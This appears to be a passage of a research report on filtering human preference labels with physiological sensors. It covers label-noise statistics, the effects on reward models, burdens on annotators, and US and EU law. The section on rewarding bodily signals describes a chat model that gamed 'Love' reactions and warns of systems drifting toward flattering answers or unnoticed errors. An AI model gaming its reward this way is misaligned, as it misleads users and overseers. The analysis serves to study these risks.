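Flipping a label, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one, turns every false alarm into a new bad label. It reduces the number of bad labels only if more than half of the flags are right. Removing flagged labels also worked better than flipping them in experiments with text-based filters. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) flagged a label when more than half of six reward models scored the rejected answer higher. They then trained a language model on the cleaned data and had another reward model score its answers. On the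 PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removing the flagged labels and 3.2 after flipping them. On the Anthropic-HH dataset, flipping helped, but slightly less than removal. Yeh and Li had no independent record of which labels were bad, so they could not calculate how many flags were false.

Halving the weight of every flagged label is a compromise between dropping and keeping it. The developer can do better by setting each label's weight according to its score, because flagged labels vary widely in how likely they are to be bad. At an AUC of 0.86 with 25% bad labels, a label scoring right at the threshold has a 23% chance of being bad, slightly below the 25% average for all labels. A label scoring 3 standard deviations above the average good label has a 91% chance. Dropping every flagged label treats these two the same. At an AUC of 0.60, even the higher-scoring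 label has only a 48% chance of being bad, so the weights would differ little. Weighting by score also requires good estimates of the base rate and of how scores relate to errors, which the developer can get only from labels of known quality.

Rechecking keeps all the data, but it can add errors when bad labels are rare. In the example with 1% bad labels, the second annotator would correct 720 of the 800 bad labels flagged but wrongly overturn about 2,440 of the 24,400 good ones, nearly tripling the share of bad labels. If a recheck is right 90% of the time, adopting its verdict helps only when more than 10% of the flagged labels are bad. The developer could instead require two people to agree before overturning a label. If their errors were independent, they would correct 648 bad labels and overturn about 244 good ones, which would lower the share of bad labels to 0.6%.

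When bad labels are common, selective rechecking can work well. At an AUC of 0.86 with 25% bad labels, rechecking the 38,500 flagged labels would leave slightly fewer bad ones than rechecking all 100,000, because it would expose fewer good labels to the second annotator's mistakes. If the AUC were 0.60 instead, the developer would have to recheck 71,400 labels and find one bad label for every 3.6 checks. Choosing labels at random would take 4 checks per bad label, so the sensors would save a tenth of the work.

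The Council similarly argued that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger further investigation. Doctors often use an imperfect first test because a more accurate one can follow it, as a biopsy follows a mammogram, but the Council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. Preference labels on factual questions do have a follow-up, because an expert can check the answers. A recheck helps less when the pair itself is flawed. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the labels their filter had flagged in one dataset and found that many came from vague or empty prompts. A second annotator would need to be able to reject such pairs.

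The Council also suggested running another independent test first, so that a higher share of the people who take the polygraph are real targets. For labels, the first test could use ordinary work records, which Peters and colleagues showed can identify a group of labels with about four times the usual error rate. If 40% of the labels in a group are bad, about 68% of the flags from a test with an AUC of 0.86 would be correct, compared with 27% if 10% are bad. This holds only if the sensor's errors are unrelated to what the work records detect. If both methods tend to flag hard pairs, the sensor adds less.

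### A break-even rule

Whether to drop a label depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let G be the cost of losing a good label and B the cost of keeping a bad one. If the chance that the label is bad is p, keeping it has an expected cost of p × B and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × G. Dropping the label is therefore worthwhile when:

p > G / (G + B)

Doctors use the same rule. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the reverse calculation, from a harm ratio of 4 to a threshold of 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%.

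For a whole group of flagged labels, p is the positive predictive value, and the break-even ratio of B to G equals the number of false alarms per bad label caught. With an AUC of 0.86 and 1% bad labels, dropping the flagged labels helps only if a bad label does at least 30 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. With 25% bad labels, the break-even ratio is 0.9 at an AUC of 0.86 and 2.6 at an AUC of 0.60.

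The developer should also apply the rule to the label right at the threshold, because the flagged labels can pass on average while those closest to the threshold fail. If dropping a good label is as harmful as keeping a bad one, the developer should drop only labels that are more likely bad than good. At an AUC of 0.86 with 25% bad labels, this means setting the threshold to catch 52% of the bad labels instead of 80%. Dropping the flagged labels would then remove about 12,900 bad labels and 5,200 good ones, so about 71% of the flags would be right. At an AUC of 0.60, the same rule would flag only about 90 of the 100,000 labels, so the test would have almost no effect.

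A reliable recheck is worthwhile when p, the probability that a label is bad, is greater than C / V, where C is the cost of the recheck and V is the value of correcting a bad label. If a recheck costs $2 and a correction is worth $20, the developer should recheck any label with more than a 10% chance of being bad. If 25% of all labels are bad, rechecking every label is worthwhile even without a sensor. The sensor is then useful only if it identifies labels whose chance of being bad is below 10%, which the developer can skip.

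The rule for dropping labels assumes that a label's value doesn't depend on how many are left. This is reasonable for small cuts but not for large ones. Suppose a bad label did four times as much harm as losing a good one, and 25% of labels were bad. A developer following the rule with no test at all would drop every label, because each one's 25% chance of being bad would exceed the 20% threshold. But good labels become more valuable as they become scarcer, so before dropping 38% or 71% of the data, a developer would need to train reward models on both the full and the reduced sets and compare them.

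## What filtering does to the reward model, and how other label checks compare

No published study seems to have compared reward models trained with and without a physiological filter. But researchers have deliberately corrupted labels, dropped whole classes of pairs and removed annotators they considered unreliable. Their results give some idea of what a physiological filter would do and how much other checks achieve without sensors.

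### How many labels are unreliable

Estimates of the share of noisy labels vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 3.6% in HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings, and at 39% in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from which Wu took the answers for the choice-swapping experiment.

The estimated share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF depends on how one explains disagreement between raters. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators on about 63% of pairs, and Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels are wrong. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were wrong on about 37% of pairs. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, that rate was about 25%. If many pairs had no better answer, much of the disagreement was not error.

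People disagree for many reasons besides carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements to the format of an answer, to personal taste and to how an AI system should refuse a request. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health prompts. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they gave coherent reasons that reflected different clinical approaches, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Other disagreements are mistakes. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), some annotators judged the safety of a whole conversation when they were supposed to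 judge only the AI system's last response.

Asking the same person twice removes differences between people as a source of disagreement. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 choices after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If participants had a fixed preference on some choices and picked at random between the two answers on the rest, the random picks would make up about 64% of choices. The true share is probably lower, because participants could also switch to "about the same", which counted as a change. Consistency also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and their ratings never moved by more than one point when they saw a pair again in reverse order.

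### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people had scored AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts on scales of about 100 points. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

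The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of unreliability, because more than half of the comparisons involved prompts that differed in harm. Among prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The inconsistent annotators' harm ratings averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half, so their inconsistency did not simply average out.

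This does not show that the new verdicts were better. Part of the link between consistency and severity may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting different people. The main lesson for a physiological filter is that removing some annotators can change the conclusions about harm drawn from the data, even when the reason for removing them sounds neutral.

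### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu reversed different shares of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two reward models on the altered labels, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, on unaltered test pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing about 33% halved the larger model's.

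Ordinary accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, fell only slightly at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures separate. If P is the probability that annotators prefer A, and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, the reward model learns a different probability:

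P′ = (1 − s) × P + s × (1 − P)

A score difference of 1 means the better answer is preferred with probability P = 0.73. Reversing 30% of the labels lowers P to 0.59, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.37, but the model still gives the better answer the higher score.

A smaller margin does no harm by itself, because halving every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged. But Wu found that rankings also changed. The smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the version trained on uncorrupted labels when 10% of labels were reversed, and 20% of pairs differently when 30% were reversed. Some of these differences might appear between any two training runs.

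Wu also had the corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model scored its own picks higher as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would see steady progress. The uncorrupted model's scores are imperfect too, because its training data included HH-RLHF's original label errors.

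Given these results, even a perfect filter that removed a 10% error rate might raise ordinary accuracy by only about one point, which a small trial could easily miss. A developer testing a filter should therefore also compare rankings on pairs with expert verdicts.

In the experiment most relevant to physiological filtering, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their margin. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left it largely intact. After the small-margin reversals, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. The result is surprising because a wrong label produces a larger gradient on the scores of an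 easy pair (0.95 at a score difference of 3) than on those of a tied pair (0.5). The experiment would be worth repeating with larger models and other data.

### Which labels a physiological filter would drop

If hard comparisons cause more effort and arousal than easy ones, a filter that drops labels given during strong bodily responses will drop many valid labels on hard pairs. This is an inference from general physiology and Wu's results, and nobody has measured the effect in preference labelling.

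A filter based on a sensor that reacts only to difficulty could look successful. Suppose 5% of labels are bad on 8,000 easy pairs and 25% on 2,000 hard ones. The sensor flags 10% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, whether or not the label is right. About 16% of the flagged labels would be bad, compared with 9% of all labels. Dropping them would reduce the bad share to 7.4%. But the developer would lose 750 of the 1,500 good labels on hard pairs, and hard pairs would shrink from 20% of the data to 12%.

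Researchers disagree about how much this loss matters. Wu reversed the labels on close pairs instead of removing them, and several experiments found that removing close pairs helps. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores and kept only those with the widest gaps. They then trained new reward models and language models, and had GPT-4 compare the language models' answers with those that annotators had originally chosen. A version of Llama 2 won 80% of these comparisons with all the data and 90% with the 60% of pairs that had the widest gaps. They reported the best-performing fraction for each model, which probably exaggerates the gain. Performance fell when they cut much further, perhaps because the remaining pairs taught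 an oversimplified preference.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that four language models did better when trained without difficult pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that close pairs can disrupt training on preferences, but they improved results by training the model to imitate the preferred answer in each close pair, without pushing it away from the other answer. Their labels came from AI ratings, so the close pairs may differ from those that people find hard.

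The disagreement is partly about what "hard" means. Some pairs are hard because the answers are equally good, and a developer loses little by dropping them. Others are hard because one answer contains a subtle medical error, or because the topic is suicide and every reply carries risks. Dropping this second kind would hardly affect the results of a test of general answer quality. A filter based on arousal might remove more of them than a filter based on score gaps, because they are the most likely to demand effort or cause distress.

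Filtering could also exclude particular people. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common spam filters on two datasets of opinions and safety ratings in which some annotators were known spammers. The filters, which look for unusual patterns of answers, often removed honest annotators who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random. Filtering worked best when it removed fewer than 5% of annotators, although spammers made up 15% of annotators in one dataset and 19% in the other.

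A physiological filter would select people differently, but it might also remove dissenters if they feel tense about giving an answer they expect to be unpopular, or people whose own experience makes a topic upsetting. If six of ten annotators judge an answer about self-harm dangerous and the filter drops three of those six for distress, a 6–4 majority that the answer is dangerous becomes a 4–3 majority that it isn't. Some developers have avoided this kind of risk by filtering very little. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that in its 2022 work, Anthropic banned only a few annotators who supplied very poor data. Anthropic did not select workers by how much they agreed, hoping that diverse data would be about as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

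An experiment could test the inference directly. Annotators would wear sensors while judging pairs with expert verdicts, and researchers would measure the false-positive rate separately for easy and hard pairs, for each topic, and for annotators who disagreed with the majority. They would then train reward models on four sets of labels: all of them, those that passed the filter, a random sample of the same size, and a random sample matched to the filtered set's mix of topics and difficulty. If the model trained on the filtered set did no better than the one trained on the matched sample, the sensors would have detected difficulty or topic but added no further information about which labels were wrong.

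### When the signal becomes part of the reward

The risks increase if the developer rewards the AI system for evoking a particular bodily response, as in Donoso's proposal to add a brain-derived value signal to the reward. Suppose the total reward is a quality score plus half of a signal score. An accurate but upsetting answer has a quality of 0.7 and a signal of 0.2, for a total of 0.8. A reassuring answer that leaves out the bad news has a quality of 0.4 and a signal of 0.9, for a total of 0.85, so training would push the system towards it.

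Something similar has happened with a cruder emotional signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained partly to get "Love" reactions from its users. Messages that had received these reactions often ended with phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the model began to overuse such phrases. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version that weighted the reactions most heavily, which sometimes repeated the word over and over. A version with a lower weight reached 2.0% without the repetition.

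Rewarding the absence of error-related brain signals would create a more serious problem. Zhu and colleagues found no clear EEG response to hallucinations that readers missed, so a system rewarded this way could improve its score by making errors that readers don't notice. Ordinary preference labels already create this incentive, because annotators also prefer answers whose errors they miss, and adding the brain signal would strengthen it.

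This risk is lower in the robot experiments. Kim and colleagues found that EEG rewards sped up learning with nearly all of the 12 people's decoders, including some that were only moderately accurate. But unlike open-ended conversation, the experiment had a clear, fixed task, which limited what the robot arm could gain by exploiting the decoder.

Using the signal only to filter labels weakens the pressure on the AI system but does not remove it. If the developer keeps only the labels annotators gave while calm, the reward model learns from the answers people choose when calm. Keeping some physiological recordings out of training altogether would at least give the developer an independent check for drift.

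### Checks that need no sensors

Developers already have several ways to find or tolerate bad labels. The table compares them by what they can detect and what they cost.

| Check | How it works | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | Several people judge the same pair | One person's lapses and careless clicks | Mistakes that most people share | One extra label per repeat |
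| Seeded questions | Some pairs have known answers | Carelessness, lack of knowledge | Bias that affects only other pairs | Writing the pairs, plus a few percent of working time |
| Consistency checks | The same person sees a pair again | Unformed preferences, lapses | Stable errors and stable bias | One extra label per repeat |
| Reliability models | An algorithm estimates each person's error rate from overlapping labels | People who are often wrong | Errors shared by the majority | Several labels on many pairs |
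| Noise-tolerant training | The training method limits the effect of doubtful labels | Scattered random errors | Errors that follow a pattern | Computing and tuning |

Repeated labels work well when most people can see the right answer. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, a majority of three reaches 65%, and a majority of nine 73%. Measuring how divided people are takes many more labels. Lin and colleagues calculate that a contested pair needs between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the desired confidence level, to estimate within 10 percentage points what share of people prefer an answer, so a developer could afford this only for a small sample.

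Ten seeded questions among 200 pairs take up only 5% of the day's work. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more of the ten right, while a careful annotator who is right 95% of the time has about a 99% chance. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* seeded pairs of identical answers, and annotators gave them the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. Such easy questions identify only people who are hardly reading. To catch someone who secretly favours one company's model, a developer would need pairs in which that model's answer is clearly worse, and the annotator must not recognise them as a test.

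Some projects combine these questions with written explanations. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to complete ten training tasks with attention tests and later explain 28% of their choices in writing. The organisers looked for poor explanations, copied text and signs of AI-written answers, and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Explanations take time to write, but unlike a skin response, they can show whether the annotator understood the pair.

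Consistency checks don't need a correct answer, so they suit questions of taste. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, they can't detect an annotator who always confuses "helpful" with "informative". They also can't detect one who always makes the vitamin D mistake. Repeating a small sample of pairs would be enough to estimate how unstable the labels are overall, but identifying which individual labels are unstable would require repeating every pair.

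Statistical models of annotator reliability get more out of overlapping labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with noise-tolerant training. The algorithm starts with a guess about the true preference on each pair and uses it to estimate how often each annotator picks A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. It then re-estimates the true preferences, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. For example, if one annotator who is right 90% of the time disagrees with two who are right 60% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the first, or 80%, even though a simple vote would go the other way. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

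On one human-labelled dataset, this raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on harder questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. Results elsewhere were mixed, and a Qwen model trained the same way did slightly worse on the harder questions, at 77.1% instead of 78.2%. Simply dropping the labels that annotators had marked as least confident gave the Llama model 36.1% and 45.2%, so using stated confidence helped, but less than the full method. This comparison is especially relevant to Donoso's idea of weighting by confidence.

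It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which annotators are reliable. The algorithm classified 29% of pairs in that dataset as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and excluded them from training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping close pairs, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The method also helped on a second dataset that had no annotator identities, where Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator. They argue that the positions still captured real differences in rating style. A control that dropped the same number of contested pairs without estimating reliability would help settle this.

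Reliability models mostly judge annotators by how often they agree with others, so a lone expert among mistaken colleagues may look like a poor annotator. The spam filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested, one of which was a reliability model, share this weakness. Noise-tolerant methods that rely on the reward model have a similar flaw. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots from partly reversed preferences, dropping labels that were unlikely under the reward model and reversing the most unlikely ones. This outperformed earlier methods when the errors were random. But a correct label that contradicts a common misconception may also be unlikely under the model. In principle, a physiological signal could help because it does not depend on other annotators' judgments or the reward model's predictions.

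### Measuring what a physiological signal would add

A developer should therefore judge sensors by what they add to these cheaper checks. Response time is another such check. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reviews evidence that people decide more slowly when their preference is weak, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to help reward models learn how strong preferences are. If a pupil response shows only that a decision was difficult, response time may already show that without the cost of a sensor.

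The most direct measurement is a regression on labels whose quality the developer knows from an independent record:

log odds that a label is bad = a + b × (ordinary checks) + c × (physiological signal)

The ordinary checks would include the reward model's score gap, the topic and length of the answers, the annotator's reading time, stated confidence and results on seeded questions, and whether a second annotator agreed. Each check has its own coefficient, written here as b. The developer fits the model with and without the last term, which is the physiological signal multiplied by its coefficient, c. If c is close to zero, the signal adds almost nothing to the ordinary checks.

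In the earlier example, strong responses were twice as common with insincere labels as with sincere ones, and a strong response raised the chance of insincerity from 10% to 18%. But suppose that, among labels with the same difficulty, reading time and checking history, strong responses are only 1.2 times as common with bad labels as with good ones. If a label has a 10% chance of being bad after the ordinary checks, a strong response raises that chance to just 12%. This effect could be statistically significant in a large trial even though it would rarely change what the developer does with a label.

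As with brain decoders, the developer should test the model on new people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studies a different question, but its design would suit this one. It divides the participants into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then rotates the groups. It repeats this procedure with ten random divisions. It also trains versions with only some of the features (ablation). For sensors, these versions would use ordinary checks alone, physiology alone and both together. Another version should include physiological recordings shuffled among the same annotator's labels on similar pairs. If the shuffled recordings help as much as the real ones, they provide information about the person or the type of pair rather than about the individual label.

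The developer should run this comparison separately for insincere, careless and mistaken labels, because averaging over all three could hide a benefit for one. The most promising cases are those that cheaper checks miss, such as when annotators answer seeded questions honestly but cheat on other pairs. When annotators haven't yet formed a preference, the developer could test whether the signal predicts who will change their answer a week later.

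If the signal still adds something, the last step is to train reward models with and without it on the same budget. Suppose sensors add 20% to the cost of each label. The developer could instead spend that money on second labels for a fifth of the pairs, chosen using work records and reading times. The reward model trained with sensor data would have to match expert verdicts more often than the one trained with second labels, including on hard pairs, over several training runs.

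Such a trial would need many annotators as well as many labels. If ordinary checks leave 3% of labels bad, 10,000 labels would include only 300 bad ones, split among the different kinds of bad label. If just 20 people supplied the 10,000 labels, at 500 each, one person with unusually reactive skin could noticeably shift the result.

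## Costs to annotators and legal limits

When a filter wrongly flags a good label, the developer loses one label among thousands, but the annotator may lose pay, a good rating or access to the platform, depending on what the developer does with the flag and what the platform allows.

### What a flag can cost

On CrowdGen, the annotation platform of the data company Appen, most projects pay only for accepted work, according to CrowdGen's *How do I avoid work rejection and non-payment?* Workers can dispute a rejection and typically get a reply within three to five business days. On Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, participants with too many rejections also lose access to the platform, according to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*

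Prolific restricts the reasons for rejection, however. Researchers may reject people who fail attention checks, clearly make little effort, or finish three standard deviations faster than the mean time. If a study takes 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4, that limit is below zero, so researchers could not reject anyone for speed. They also may not reject someone for spending too little time on one page or for missing an arbitrary threshold on the researcher's own measure. They can exclude such data from their analysis, but they still have to pay for it.

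A physiological score looks most like one of these internal measures, so a developer using Prolific could probably drop a flagged label but would still have to pay for it. Other developers could adopt the same rule so that annotators don't lose pay when the sensor is wrong.

Mechanical Turk, where Chang and colleagues recruited workers for their gaze study, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* explains that workers there got no pay for rejected tasks. Amazon recommended rejecting only work that showed no effort, and considered it inappropriate to penalise someone who had misunderstood the task. By that standard, an annotator should not lose pay for a mistaken label, even if the label was correctly flagged.

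Companies differ in how they treat complaints. If Prolific overturns a rejection, the participant gets paid and keeps a clean record. If it upholds the rejection, the decision is final unless the participant has new evidence. HumanSignal's *Removal, disputes & appeals* offers annotators a formal appeal against task rejections and quality decisions. The transcription company Rev, by contrast, treats closing a freelancer's account as final and answers no questions about it, according to Rev's *Why Was My Account Deactivated?*

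Annotators would find it difficult to appeal a physiological flag even under generous rules. Someone accused of writing a lazy explanation can point to what they wrote, but an annotator can't show why their skin conductance rose during one pair of answers, and the developer holds the recording. An expert could settle a dispute about a factual question, but not one about taste. At a minimum, annotators should know the consequences of a flag before they agree to wear a sensor. The University of Pittsburgh similarly advises researchers to state in consent forms when they will reject someone's work.

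### Who would get the false flags

Small differences in false-positive rates can lead to large differences in pay. Suppose a developer rejects any batch of 100 labels in which the test flags more than 15. If the flags are independent of each other, an honest annotator with a false-positive rate of 10% would lose about 4% of their batches, while one with a rate of 20% would lose about 87%. A developer who knew only the workforce's average rate would not see this difference.

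Such differences are plausible, given the National Research Council's conclusion that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the responses that examiners expect from deceptive people. The council concluded the same about truthful people whom others believe to be guilty. If this applies to labelling, one false flag could lead to more, because an annotator who knows they are under suspicion may respond more strongly the next day.

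The equipment can also work less well for some people. Some people's skin conductance barely changes. Optical heart-rate sensors measure light reflected from the skin, and darker skin absorbs more light. Glasses can reflect the infrared light that eye trackers use. These problems are reasons to test a filter on a varied group of people, but they do not show how large the differences would be with a given device.

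Which annotators are harmed also depends on the scoring rule. A filter that flags strong responses would rarely flag someone whose skin conductance hardly changes, whether or not they were honest. A filter that flags missing responses, such as the proposed check for annotators who never react to swapped choices, might flag the same person constantly. If the developer also rejects labels with unusable recordings, people whom the sensor reads badly would lose work even without a suspicious signal. A developer should therefore measure false flags and unusable recordings separately for different groups of annotators, and offer people the same work at the same pay without a sensor.

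### The US polygraph law

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* restricts lie detector tests of employees and job applicants. Its definition of a lie detector includes polygraphs, voice stress analysers and "any other similar device" used to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. A lie detector need not record the breathing, sweating and cardiovascular activity that define a polygraph.

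Employers covered by the Act may not require, request or suggest a test, so asking for volunteers does not avoid the ban. Employers also may not punish someone for refusing, and the Act limits waivers of these rights. Using the results is a separate violation, so a company that only dropped flagged labels could break the law even if it never disciplined anyone.

The Act does not apply to government employers. It exempts certain defence and security work, FBI contractors, security firms and investigations involving drugs, with a limited exemption for other ongoing investigations. This last exemption might let a labelling firm test particular annotators it suspected of taking bribes, but not routinely check everyone's labels. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the exemptions for private employers allow polygraphs but no other lie detectors. An official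 February 2026 copy of the Act's definitions and prohibitions lists no amendments to them.

A filter that uses skin conductance to find insincere labels plausibly falls under this definition, because calling a label insincere is a judgement about the annotator's honesty. This is true even if, as a developer could argue, the filter scores labels rather than people and no examiner gives an opinion.

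The law is less likely to cover a gaze tracker that records whether someone looked at both answers, though it could become relevant if the developer used the recording to dispute an annotator's statement that they had read everything. Under the regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, voice stress systems count as lie detectors even if nobody gives an opinion on honesty, but the definition has no such rule for eye trackers. Written and oral honesty tests are not lie detectors, according to J. J. Keller's *801.2 Definitions*, so a developer can ask annotators to confirm or explain their choices without using one.

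Many annotators work as contractors, and it is unsettled whether the Act protects them. The Act defines "employer" broadly, to include anyone acting in an employer's interest towards an employee, but its list of definitions omits "employee". A court might look at how closely the company controls the work rather than at what the contract calls the worker.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

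The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025). In *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Commission interprets the ban broadly in several ways that matter for labelling.

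- The ban covers intentions as well as emotions. The guidelines' examples of emotions include surprise, embarrassment, shame and satisfaction.
- It applies to inferences from biometric data, which the guidelines take to include EEG, heartbeats, eye movements and typing patterns.
- A workplace can be virtual, and contractors, trainees and volunteers have the same protection as employees. The ban also covers recruitment.

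On this reading, a developer could not use Zhang and colleagues' satisfaction decoder on annotators at work, or measure their pupils to detect surprise when they see their choice again. The guidelines also mention lie detectors as a use of emotion recognition, so the ban probably covers a filter for insincerity too.

The medical exception covers only approved medical devices used for therapy, and the safety exception covers threats to life and health but not fraud. Under the guidelines, a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains illegal even if the employer wants to protect annotators. This would limit any continuous monitoring of the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about. But the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so an employer could in principle use a sensor that detected only tiredness.

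Under the guidelines, a university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see where they look, but not to detect anxiety or arousal. By analogy, a developer could record that an annotator never looked at answer B. Inferring from the same recording that the annotator was bored would probably be illegal, since the guidelines list measuring employees' boredom as a banned use.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act. Its main changes postpone the duties for high-risk systems and add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images,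 but they do not relax the workplace ban.

Emotion recognition outside workplaces and education is generally legal but high-risk. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the duties for such systems now apply from 2 December 2027. These duties could affect a website that reads the emotions of unpaid visitors as they vote on chatbot answers.

### Biometric data, neural data and platform work

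EU data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, covering only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. An EEG recording that a developer uses only to score labels might therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under data protection law. It would still be personal data if the developer could link it to the annotator, and it might reveal health data, which the law specially protects.

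In the United States, Colorado's House Bill 24-1058 and California's Senate Bill 1223, both from 2024, extended state privacy laws to neural data. Both bills cover measurements of the peripheral nervous system, so they might apply to skin conductance as well as EEG. Colorado's privacy law generally excludes people acting as employees, which would limit how much it protects annotators.

A newer EU law may restrict physiological filters more than the AI Act does. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bars companies that organise paid work through apps or websites from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". The ban also protects contractors, covers non-biometric data and has no exception for medical or safety reasons. It applies to work done in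 the EU, wherever the company is based. A labelling platform that sells its workers' judgements to AI developers would probably be covered, but a developer's own in-house team might not be.

The Directive would also make it hard to keep the scoring rule and the flags secret as a defence against countermeasures. Platforms must tell workers what data their automated systems collect, which main parameters affect decisions and how important each one is. Only a human may decide to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons for closing one or for refusing to pay someone. It must also reply to a request for review within two weeks.

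EU countries had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all the others missed it. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted laws, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Annotators elsewhere may have to wait before they can use the Directive against a private company.

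Workers' privacy is already a source of conflict in the industry. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* reported an accusation that Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, was spying on the workers who produce it.

### Which uses the rules probably cover

The table applies these laws to several possible checks. Its entries are interpretations of the texts, not court rulings.

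| Use | US polygraph law, if annotators are employees | EU ban on inferring emotions at work | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance or pupil size to find insincere labels | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| EEG to estimate confidence or effort | Probably legal | Unsettled | Probably illegal |
| Gaze to check whether someone looked at both answers | Probably legal | Probably legal | Probably legal if disclosed |
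| Recording scrolling or time on the page | Legal | Legal | Legal if disclosed |
| Laboratory study with consenting volunteers | Legal unless they are employees | Probably legal | Probably does not apply |

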